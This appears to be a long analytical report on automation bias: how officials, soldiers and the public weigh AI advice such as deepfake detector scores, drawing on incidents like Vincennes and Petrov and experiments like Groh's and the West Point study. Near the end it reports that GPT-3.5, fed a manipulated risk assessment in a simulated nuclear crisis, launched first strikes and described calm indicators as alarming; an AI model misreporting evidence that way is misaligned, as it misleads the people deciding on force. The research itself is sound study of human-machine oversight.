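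The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 on the Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army trained operators to trust the software, an arrangement suited to heavy missile attack. Iraq fired few missiles, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot batteries. The batteries therefore had millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft, and even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. The hospital video involved the same base-rate problem. A warning that would have been convincing during a heavy attack was weak evidence when there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

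*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the army's approach to the Patriot as biased towards the system. That seems more accurate than blaming the Patriot crew in the Tornado incident, who had no evidence on their screens that the computer was wrong. In the cockpit experiment, the gauges were always available and correct. The Patriot crew's only other source was a transponder reply that never came, and they could not tell from its absence whether the target was a missile or an aircraft with a broken transponder.

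### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combined radar tracks and identification signals on shared displays. The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with the crew's reports. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

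The misidentification began when an operator read a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. The investigators thought the code had come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military planes shared. The operator's equipment was probably still pointed there after the airliner had moved on. Once the crew believed that an F-14 was approaching, they interpreted later data to fit that belief. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. The large displays did not show altitude, so a crew member had to call it up on a small screen and compare successive readings to see whether the plane was climbing.

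Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a large part. Kahn and colleagues count the case as a bias against automation, but the crew accepted one electronic reading, the military code, and overlooked others. They settled on an explanation early and kept the data that suited it, rather than trusting or doubting the machine in general. The police officers in Romeo and Conti's review treated advice in much the same way. A leader who has already concluded that an enemy staged a video could do the same with a detector's result.

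### Stanislav Petrov's doubt

In the September 1983 false alarm described earlier, the Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust. The public account comes mostly from interviews Petrov gave after the Cold War, and there is no published Soviet investigation to compare with the American and British ones.

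Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, so a warning of five was poor evidence of one. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although missiles launched from the United States would not yet have been within its range. He later put the odds that the warning was real at about even, so his decision also depended on a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

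Petrov is famous because he was right, and one success cannot show that distrust is generally the better policy. But he had three things the Patriot crew lacked: an idea, independent of the satellites, of what a real attack would look like, knowledge of the system's weaknesses, and a second sensor to consult. For a doubtful video, the equivalents would be knowing how the event would appear in other sources if it had happened, having the detector's failure rates on similar footage, and consulting a source that does not depend on the file.

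### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training can reduce commission errors if it covers them specifically. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the same kind of simulated flights, alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some that they must and also how to avoid omission and commission errors. The last group averaged 2.6 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.8 for those told only that they could check. Those told only that they must check averaged 3.3, which was not reliably better than 3.8. Neither a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a difference, and nothing reduced omission errors. Even the best-trained group still obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions, so a government that briefs its analysts on automation bias should expect to reduce errors but not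 eliminate them.

In a simulated hiring task with 93 participants, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found in *Check the box!* that people warned that the AI could err checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Stressing participants' responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

Evidence on whether accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. *Check the box!* cites flight simulations in which people made responsible for overall performance or accuracy showed less bias, so Romeo and Conti go a little too far in concluding that accountability lacks empirical support. Mosier and colleagues, however, found that holding professional pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Telling analysts that their careers depend on the verdict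 could also push them towards the tool, since following an approved tool is easier to defend than overruling it.

Several researchers have proposed showing users how uncertain the machine is, but Romeo and Conti cite little direct evidence that this works, and one of their studies found that feedback meant to match trust to accuracy did not help. Biswas found that detectors' stated confidence was unreliable on unfamiliar fakes, so a wrong uncertainty figure could also reassure people who would otherwise have been careful.

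Explaining an AI's output has mostly failed to reduce overreliance. Among 92 radiologists reading mammograms, heat maps that marked the suspicious area improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong. Other studies in Romeo and Conti's review found that complex explanations overloaded people and very simple ones misled them. In an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with AI help, and explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze alone. A deepfake detector that puts a coloured patch over a speaker's mouth does not make checking easier, because the official cannot tell whether the patch marks a real trace of editing. An explanation such as "The edit begins at 0:41, and this earlier upload lacks it" does, because anyone can compare the two files.

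Having people judge before they see the AI's advice is the best-supported way to reduce overreliance, but it has drawbacks. Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide first. People disliked these methods, but the methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. In another experiment, people assessing a defendant's guilt agreed with wrong AI assessments more often when they saw them before making their own. In medical diagnosis, however, Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall. Some of those who judged first clung to their own answer, and others became too trusting after the AI agreed with them.

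For a video, Bayes' rule gives another reason to decide first. It needs an estimate from before the test, and analysts who have already seen a score of 0.91 can no longer give one uninfluenced by it. They could write down their estimate and reasons, then open the score and update by the tool's likelihood ratio on similar footage. Because the ratio fixes the size of the update, it limits how far they can stick to their first estimate. Writing the estimate down takes a few minutes, which most crises allow. Time matters because one experiment in the review found that people with less time to decide stayed closer to the AI's answer.

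### Videos without a gauge to check

The students in the flight simulator could find the correct answer elsewhere on the screen. Someone judging a video usually can't do this, which changes what counts as overreliance. If an official with no other source judges 60% of videos correctly unaided and the tool judges 78% correctly, the official will do better by following the tool every time, even though that means repeating all its mistakes. A study that counted every such mistake as automation bias would overstate the problem.

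People may be less likely to question a tool when it raises no alarm than when it does. In Romeo and Conti's review, people had more trouble noticing a target that the AI had missed than a false alarm, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that overreliance is strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal. For a deepfake detector, the equivalent is classifying a file as authentic. Many detectors miss a large share of fakes, so officials may be least critical of the result they should give the least weight.

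Governments in a crisis may also get less feedback. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people become more careful when they notice a failure, but a government may learn only months later whether a video was genuine, or never. If it denounces a genuine video, witnesses and journalists have a reason to prove it wrong, but an unchallenged fake that passed the detector will look like another success. The tool can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of eye specialists' cases in which clinicians grew more confident after using an AI assistant, even when it had led them from a right answer to a wrong one. Institutions can persist in such errors for years. Kahn and colleagues describe how the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 branch managers because of a faulty accounting system, despite substantial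 evidence of the fault.

A government can create some of the missing feedback. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and then tell the screener whether they spotted them. An intelligence office could similarly mix clips it knows to be genuine or fake into its analysts' ordinary work, including clips that the detector gets wrong, and tell them the answer the same day. The experiments with changing reliability suggest that seeing the detector fail would keep analysts checking. This practice would still teach them only about the kinds of fake that the office had collected or made.

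## Experiments in which people judge videos with a detector's advice

Few experiments have shown people a deepfake detector's verdict and measured how it changed their own. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021; published in PNAS in January 2022) is the best known, with 15,016 participants in two online studies. Both the detector and the fakes belong to an older generation, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current tools, though the way people respond to advice may have changed less.

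### What participants did

In the larger study, 9,492 people judged videos one at a time on a website that told them half were deepfakes. The researchers paid 304 of them, and the rest found the site themselves. For each video, a participant:

1. watched a ten-second clip of an unknown actor saying something uncontroversial;
2. moved a slider between "100% confidence" that the clip was not a deepfake and "100% confidence" that it was, with an even chance in the middle;
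3. saw the model's estimate of the probability that the clip was a deepfake;
4. could move the slider again.

The model had beaten 2,115 others in a competition that ended in 2020. It found faces in a sample of frames and scored them, much as TwinD does. Half of the 50 main clips were fakes from the same competition, mostly face swaps, and their makers had altered only the picture.

| Who judged the 50 clips | Correct |
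|---|---|
| Paid participants, alone | 66% |
| The same participants after seeing the model's probability | 73% |
| Paid participants' answers, averaged for each clip | 76% |
| The model alone | 80% |

According to the paper's abstract, participants who saw the model's prediction were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but this is true only of their averaged answers. The typical participant gained seven points of accuracy from the advice and would have gained 14 by copying the model every time. The model's main advantage was in detecting fakes. It caught 84% of them, while the participants caught 57%. Both recognised about three-quarters of the genuine clips.

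A later paper, *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), makes the combination of person and machine look better than it was. It compares Groh's 73% with the model's 65% on all 4,000 clips in the competition's final test, and concludes that cooperation gives the best results. But on the 50 clips that the participants saw, the model scored 80%.

Participants mostly ignored the advice. They moved the slider in 24% of trials and switched between "real" and "fake" in 12%. The median participant spent 22 seconds on the first answer and three on the second. On the 40 clips that the model got right, answers became 10.4% more accurate on average, and on the other ten they became 2.7% less accurate. That small loss probably understates the effect of a wrong verdict, because the published percentages imply that the model was undecided on about seven of those ten clips and wrong on only three. The largest drop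 in accuracy was 18%, on a blurry fake that the model rated 28% likely to be fake.

### Two leaders the model misjudged

The researchers also included one fake and one genuine video each of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin. The model gave the fake Kim video a 2% chance of being fake and the fake Putin video an 8% chance. Before seeing these numbers, 56% of participants correctly identified the Kim video as fake, and afterwards 34% did. For the Putin video, the share fell from 70% to 55%. The number of correct answers therefore fell by about two fifths for Kim and one fifth for Putin.

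Groh and colleagues suggest that the model failed because it was trained on face swaps, while these fakes changed the leaders' lip movements. Participants could draw on knowledge the model lacked, such as whether Putin speaks English in public or would say such a thing. Two videos are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are closer than the other 50 to what a government would face, because they show known leaders and a type of fake that the detector had not been trained on.

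Every participant gave an answer before seeing the model's. Judging first is the best-supported remedy for overreliance in other fields, but here it did not prevent large losses. It may have reduced them, though there is no way to tell because the experiment had no group that saw the advice first.

The same people therefore gave the detector too little weight on the face swaps and too much on the lip-sync fakes. Telling them to trust the tool more, or less, would have helped with one kind of video and hurt with the other. The participants needed to know which kind they were watching, and the probability on the screen did not indicate this, because a score of 2% looks equally certain whether or not the detector was trained on that type of fake.

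### Keeping the two judgements apart

If people cannot tell good advice from bad, an alternative is not to show it to them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed Groh's data and nine other collections to test a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. One person judges the video without seeing the detector's verdict.
2. The detector judges it separately.
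3. If the two agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the verdict either, judges the video and settles the matter.

When the detector is right, the rule gives the right answer if at least one of the two people would be right. When the detector is wrong, both people have to be right. If each person is right with probability p, the detector is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the rule is

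q × [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q) × p²

With p at 66%, the rule is right on 88% of the videos that the detector gets right and 44% of those it gets wrong. The detector was right on 78% of the 54 videos in the reanalysis, so the rule's expected accuracy is about 79%. The formula also implies that the rule beats a single unaided person whenever the detector does better than guessing.

On Groh's videos, the rule was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than letting people see the advice (95% interval 1.1 to 7.8). It needed a second person for 42% of the videos. The gain was 8.4 points when the first person came from the least accurate third of participants, but 0.9 points, which could be chance, when they came from the most accurate third. A government with skilled analysts might therefore gain very little from the rule.

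The advantage comes from how each method settles disagreements between a person and the detector. Across all ten collections, when the detector was right and the person had disagreed with it, people who saw its advice adopted it 34% of the time, while a second person judging independently sided with the detector 71% of the time. When the detector was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the detector's answer 47% of the time.

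So the rule does 10.4 points better than advice when the detector is right and 11.9 points worse when it is wrong. If those averages held everywhere, the rule would do better overall only where the detector was right more than about 53% of the time. The detectors in these collections were right 77% of the time, but several face detectors tested since then were right close to 50% of the time on unfamiliar fakes.

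The two leaders' videos fall below that line. The last column gives the share of pairs in which both people would have called the video fake, as the rule requires when the detector has judged it real.

| Fake video | Model's probability of a fake | Right, alone | Right, after seeing the advice | Right, under the confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un | 2% | 56% | 34% | 31% |
| Vladimir Putin | 8% | 70% | 55% | 49% |

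Copying the model's answer would have been wrong both times. When a detector has never seen a type of fake, any rule that counts its judgment gives worse results than ignoring it. The confirmation rule gives the detector slightly more influence than participants gave it when they read its score.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) also compared the rule with a majority vote of three people on Groh's videos and found the rule 7.9 points more accurate (95% interval 3.5 to 12.6). Across six collections, the rule was also more accurate than majority votes of up to 15 people, and it used between 28% and 44% fewer human judgements than the three-person vote. It was less accurate than the detector alone in all six. People and detectors agreed more often than their accuracy alone would produce, which limits how many of each other's mistakes they can correct.

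These results depend on the detector being at least as good as the average person, and whether it is varies with the material. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that an algorithm was much better than people at judging still images of faces, but that people were better than an algorithm at judging videos. The video algorithm also tended to label real clips as fake. An office that adopts the rule because it works on profile photographs could lose accuracy by applying it to videos of speeches.

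Under this rule, changing the detector's threshold shifts the balance between the two kinds of error, which suits crisis decisions. If the threshold is so low that the detector flags everything, a video passes as genuine only when both people call it genuine. If it is so high that the detector flags nothing, a video counts as fake only when both people call it fake. The detector contributes nothing at either extreme. A government could use a high threshold before publicly denouncing a video as fake and a low one before acting on a video.

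Unlike Bayes' rule, the confirmation rule ignores both the size of the score and how likely a fake was before anyone watched the video. But people can apply it without the error rates from similar footage that Bayes' rule requires, as long as they believe the detector is better than guessing. A government that has good error rates should probably use Bayes' rule with them. The confirmation rule is a reasonable fallback for a government that has none, provided it has some reason to think the detector works on that type of footage at all.

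### Journalists and intelligence analysts

The participants in these studies were members of the public, and Groh and colleagues note that they did not recruit fact-checkers or forensic specialists. Professionals differ from the public mainly in that they can consult sources besides the clip.

Saniat Sohrawardi, Matthew Wright and two colleagues used a role-playing game called *Dungeons & Deepfakes* to study how journalists use a detector. According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024), they put 24 American journalists into invented breaking-news stories and let them choose how to verify the videos. The journalists could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for newsrooms. Unlike experiments that collect ratings on a slider, the game recorded when journalists turned to the tool and how they combined it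 with their usual methods. A reporter who played an early version for South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes* had to vet a story that would have been major news if true.

The researchers concluded that the journalists checked diligently but sometimes relied too heavily on the detector's result. This is a qualitative finding from 24 people, so it gives no rate to compare with Groh's. But it suggests that people can rely too heavily on a detector even when they have other sources and are in the habit of consulting them. A journalist on a deadline may stop checking once a detector gives a result.

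Researchers have also asked professionals what they want from a detector. *Towards an All-in-One Media Forensics Tool* (2026), the University of Zurich's announcement of a talk by Wright, describes studies with 30 US-based intelligence analysts, 24 American journalists and 11 Bangladeshi journalists. Wright concludes that they need a single tool for video, audio and images, with an interface that helps them navigate the different analyses. Bezzaoui, Jarvers and colleagues interviewed practitioners in journalism, security and finance, who shared a concern about "black-box" tools, which give a verdict without showing the reasons for it.

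These are reasonable requests, but a tool that professionals like may not make their judgements more accurate. An all-in-one tool could even lead analysts to count several related analyses as independent evidence, unless it showed how much the analyses depend on each other. Most developers have probably not measured this.

### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Groh's experiment tested one way of displaying uncertainty by showing participants a probability instead of a label. The probabilities for the two leaders' fakes were badly wrong, and participants had no way of knowing this. Groh and colleagues propose also showing other information, such as how well people and the model each perform on videos of that type. This would have been useful even for their 50 clips, because the model did poorly on genuine clips of two people, which participants judged without difficulty, and slightly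 better than the paid participants on grainy, blurry or dark clips. There seems to be no published test of whether such information helps people decide when to overrule a deepfake detector.

Explanations of individual verdicts have not reliably helped people on other tasks. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues also reanalysed 16 experimental conditions in which people judged written reviews or images of skin lesions after seeing an AI's answer with its reasons, or the reasons alone. The reasons did not consistently improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The confirmation rule was clearly more accurate in 11 of the 16 conditions. It did worse in three, all from a study of fake hotel reviews in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so a second person's judgment was little better than chance.

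One display designed for video exaggerates the traces that a model has found, so that a manipulated face looks distorted. In online tests, this made fakes much easier to recognise. The result fits the earlier finding that explanations help when they make the answer easier to check. However, the display can reveal only what the model has detected, so a lip-sync fake that the model misses would appear undistorted. A viewer who has learned to expect distortion could then find that fake more convincing than before.

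People's confidence is a poor guide to when they need help. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 young adults short videos of public figures, with sound. They correctly identified 79% of the genuine videos and 72% of the fakes, but rated their confidence almost the same for both (3.57 and 3.56 out of 5). An analyst who uses the detector only when unsure would therefore leave many fakes unchecked.

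Feedback improves people's accuracy only modestly. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge 40 videos, told them the correct answer after each one, and then had them judge the same 40 again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. On clips from the collection that Groh used, it rose from 59.5% to 68.2%. On the second set, participants changed their verdict about a third of the time. Mixing known clips into analysts' work may keep them checking the detector, but these results suggest it would do little to improve their own ability to spot deepfakes.

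### Stakes, opponents and superiors

None of these experiments involved high stakes, a hostile source or a chain of command. Groh's paid participants earned $7.28 an hour, with a 20% bonus for the most accurate tenth, and their wrong answers harmed no one. The journalists' game came closer to high stakes because its stories mattered within the fiction, but a mistaken publication had no consequences after the session.

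To test one feature of a crisis, Groh and colleagues used an established exercise to make some participants angry before they judged the videos. Angry participants were 5.2 points less accurate on genuine videos but no less accurate on fakes. The effect was only just statistically significant, and a similar attempt in the smaller study did not measurably change participants' emotions. After participants had seen the model's probability, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant. A detector might therefore make angry people less likely to dismiss real footage, although the evidence for this is slight.

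With each further video, paid participants also became 0.9% more likely to call any video fake, so by the end they were better at catching fakes and worse at recognising genuine footage. They knew that half the videos were fake but could not find out whether their answers were right. Officials who have spent a week looking at forgeries may be similarly suspicious when a genuine video arrives, and they do not know what share of videos are fake. Participants in the *Diverse Misinformation* study, who did not know to look for fakes, were right 51% of the time. They were not offered a detector, and people who do not suspect that a video is fake have no reason to use one.

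A hostile source would change the results more than any of this. The fakes in Groh's main set came from a competition and weren't chosen to fool this particular model. If an opponent released only fakes that the detector passes, the confirmation rule would catch a fake only when two people in a row called it fake. Groh's paid participants caught 57% of fakes on their own, so two of them would both catch about a third. Seeing the detector's verdict would probably also make people less accurate, as it did on the Kim and Putin videos. A person who never consulted the detector would then do best, but nobody in the office would know that at the time.

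In all the online experiments, the person who watched the video also made the final decision. In a government, an analyst watches the video, a superior reads the analyst's summary, and someone else decides. This difference especially affects the confirmation rule, which nobody in these studies has yet worked under. Berger and colleagues calculated its results by pairing answers from people who had worked alone, so the second person did not know that a colleague and the detector had disagreed. If an office calls in a second analyst only to settle disagreements, that analyst will know there was one, and a junior analyst who learns what a superior concluded may not feel free to disagree. An office could preserve some of the second analyst's independence by also sending them some of the videos on which the first analyst and the detector agreed, without marking which are which, and by having the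 more senior person judge last.

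## Experiments and exercises with military personnel

Soldiers train to make life-and-death decisions, so they may treat a machine's advice differently than volunteers in online studies do. Researchers have tested military personnel with AI aids that identify aircraft or recommend targets, though apparently not with deepfake detectors. The results are mixed. In one experiment, future officers rarely adopted a machine's mistakes, and in another, serving personnel trusted a machine less than they trusted a human officer. At a NATO exercise, however, experienced planners reportedly acted on a fake video.

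### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest of these experiments gave a military task to civilians, and a later study of cadets reused its design. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants had to identify an aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

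After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the team member as extensively tested or still in training, and whether the recommendation was right. An "extensively tested" algorithm was therefore wrong about as often as one still in training.

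Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index from 0 to 1. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and well-informed people to fall in between. In their model, someone at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI. The chance peaked at 25% and fell to 16% at the top. The curve comes from a formula for the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the odds), in which b is the index:

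log-odds = constant + 1.289 b − 1.547 b²

The formula peaks at b = 0.42 and returns to the beginners' level at b = 0.83. The best-informed participant scored 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, so the 16% is for a score that nobody reached. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. In the raw averages, the rate peaks earlier, near the average score of 0.22, and then declines. The evidence that a little knowledge makes people more willing to follow AI is therefore fairly good, but there is little evidence about experts.

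Switching is also a loose measure of automation bias, because it includes people who corrected a wrong answer on good advice. Another of the researchers' analyses comes closer to measuring the bias. Among people who had done badly in practice and then changed an answer to match the algorithm, the share who moved from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. People who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing which advice to take.

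Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. They therefore had good reason to listen to an adviser who had passed extensive tests, and much of the switching was sensible given what they knew. An official judging a modern deepfake by eye may be in a similar position. The difference between 20% and 25% is too small to justify choosing analysts by how much they know about AI.

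### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against a guide to the three features.

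| Outcome in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all trials | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, in trials where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer, as a share of all trials | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the top row seem to include every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. Five rounds for each of 702 people, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would give 1,560 trials, close to the 1,592 in the table. The AI was right in about half of these, so following it could not cause a mistake. Excluding that half roughly doubles both rates. The adjusted model uses only trials with wrong advice (870 of them) and controls for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age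 and sex. Its 95% intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

By either measure, the cadets made the mistake less than half as often. The 8.3% is the better starting point for a government that wants to know how often a young officer would adopt a detector's wrong verdict, because it applies to cases where the machine is wrong. Even this rate understates the danger to someone who starts with the right answer, because it includes people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not switch to it. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds and civilians in 52%. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, cadets abandoned about 11% of their right answers when given wrong advice, and civilians about 35%.

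Kahn and colleagues treat the bottom row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice. The counts do not support this. If the AI was right in half of the trials, then 45% of all trials is about 90% of the trials with right advice. For all of these to be refusals of a correction, participants would have to have been wrong at first in at least nine of every ten trials with right advice. Most of the 45% must therefore be trials in which participants already had the right answer. Since the cadets were probably right at first more often, they may have been more willing to accept a correction even though the two groups' totals are equal.

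Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as good training, since officers should ask how well a system has been tested. In this experiment, however, the description gave no information about accuracy. A vendor that assures a government its deepfake detector has passed extensive tests would benefit from the same habit, so the government has reason to ask for error rates on comparable footage instead.

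The reason the cadets did better is less clear. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three years in which AI tools became much more common. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little, but they accept that wider exposure to AI since 2022 explains some of the cadets' higher scores on the AI index. The cadets also all attended one American academy, and 72% of them were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit.

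The model also gives no evidence that knowledge of AI caused the difference. After controlling for cadet status, neither AI background nor practice scores had a measurable effect on following wrong advice. Military training could explain the remaining difference, but so could selection for a demanding academy or more effort on the survey. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the result, because the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. In the article, Horowitz calls the cadets' training "probably not representative of the average military right now".

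The design also did not test for omission errors. When participants got no recommendation, they could not revise their answer, so the experiment cannot show how an officer reacts when a detector raises no flag.

### Israeli personnel and strike recommendations

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments that came closer to a decision to use force than identifying an aircraft on a screen does. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system that the military uses in choosing targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

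*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and more detailed information removed it. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

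The researchers call the result algorithmic aversion, but that term implies that the rejected advice was better. Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile is a question of fact, but the right answer to a proposed strike depends on law, morality and how much civilian harm a target justifies. The experiment therefore measures a preference for human sources. That preference may be reasonable, because a commander can question an officer and hold the officer responsible. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants gave the AI too much weight, since they might have given it too much and the officers even more.

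According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. To show that this extra detail improves judgement, an experiment would have to find that people accept more good recommendations and fewer bad ones. Equal approval rates for AI and human sources do not show this. A deepfake detector that lists its reasons might make people more likely to accept its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones.

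According to a reader's summary of the paper on the same blog, men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that pattern extends to video, an official's feelings about the country shown may influence the decision as much as the detector does.

Reports from the war in Gaza seem to contradict the experiment. Serhan (2024) writes in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare Norm* that Israeli officers told reporters they sometimes defer to programs that suggest bombing targets. Press accounts of one such program, Lavender, described operators approving its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong. They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept.

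If they are right, the experiment and the field reports may describe different things. Someone who hesitates over a single recommendation in a survey may approve it quickly when superiors have already decided what score is good enough and dozens more recommendations are waiting. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that procedures can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if no operator is biased. For example, an intelligence office that ordered its analysts to report every video scoring above 0.9 as fake would rely too much on its detector, and training the analysts would not help.

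### A simulated nuclear warning

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis that put 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's. Only 9% of them had a military affiliation, so the experiment tested a military decision mostly on people outside the military.

Each participant worked through five crises between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. They read 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch, and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data, although Tao had manipulated it. For one group, the assessments in the first four crises were all reasonable. For the other, one greatly exaggerated the risk. In the fifth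 crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

| Group | Struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

The percentages and the total of 113 people imply 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. The apparent tripling therefore comes from eight extra people, and a repeat could easily produce a much larger or smaller effect. The choice of 67% as the AI's estimate may also have mattered. Across all the scenarios, participants tended to strike once they put the chance of an enemy launch at about 61%, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate would have been just past that point.

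Tao acknowledges that the experiment had no group with a human adviser. Participants might have followed a trusted human analyst just as often, in which case they were relying too much on advice in general. The comparison in *Black Box Warfare* includes such a group but apparently no group without advice.

Seeing the AI fail once during training seems to have removed its influence, and Tao recommends showing operators such failures. This fits older findings that people who notice a machine's mistakes start checking it again. But the fifth crisis tested only a false alarm. If the AI had correctly warned of an attack that the indicators missed, the group that had seen it fail might have ignored that warning too. Training that shows analysts a detector failing on lip-sync fakes should teach them to distrust it on those, and should also check that they still trust it on face swaps.

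Tao gives reasons why a real crisis could produce either more or less overreliance. Officials would probably make more effort than survey participants, and leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also face more stress and far more data, and might have seen the system give good results for years instead of four times.

Tao also ran the experiment on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with ten runs in each condition. Neither launched in the fifth crisis without the AI's assessment. With an assessment from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not give the assessment as a reason and described the calm indicators as alarming. Both models are long out of date, but in any office that uses a language model to draft its briefs, a detector's verdict could still change how the draft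 describes the other evidence. The reader would then count the same verdict twice.

### The NATO exercise

In late 2025 the deepfake detection company Reality Defender worked with NATO's Allied Command Transformation and the NATO Communications and Information Agency on an experiment on "cognitive warfare", the attempt to influence how an opponent thinks and decides. Experienced military planners had to decide what to do in a fictional conflict, based on a mix of accurate reports and deepfakes that the company had made. According to the company, which Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* quotes at length, the planners repeatedly set aside accurate reports in favour of one fabricated news video and ordered military action in a region called Valkenvania.

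Reality Defender, which made the fake and sells detectors, concludes that armed forces urgently need automated detection. It does not report how many planners took part, how many believed the video or what they would have ordered without it. Biometric Update adds that experienced planners are no better than anyone else at spotting deepfakes, but the account it quotes includes no such comparison. The exercise also included hostile AI analysis tools, and Reality Defender does not separate their influence from the video's. It is reasonable to believe that some planners were fooled, but the account gives no rate to compare with the cadets' 8.3%.

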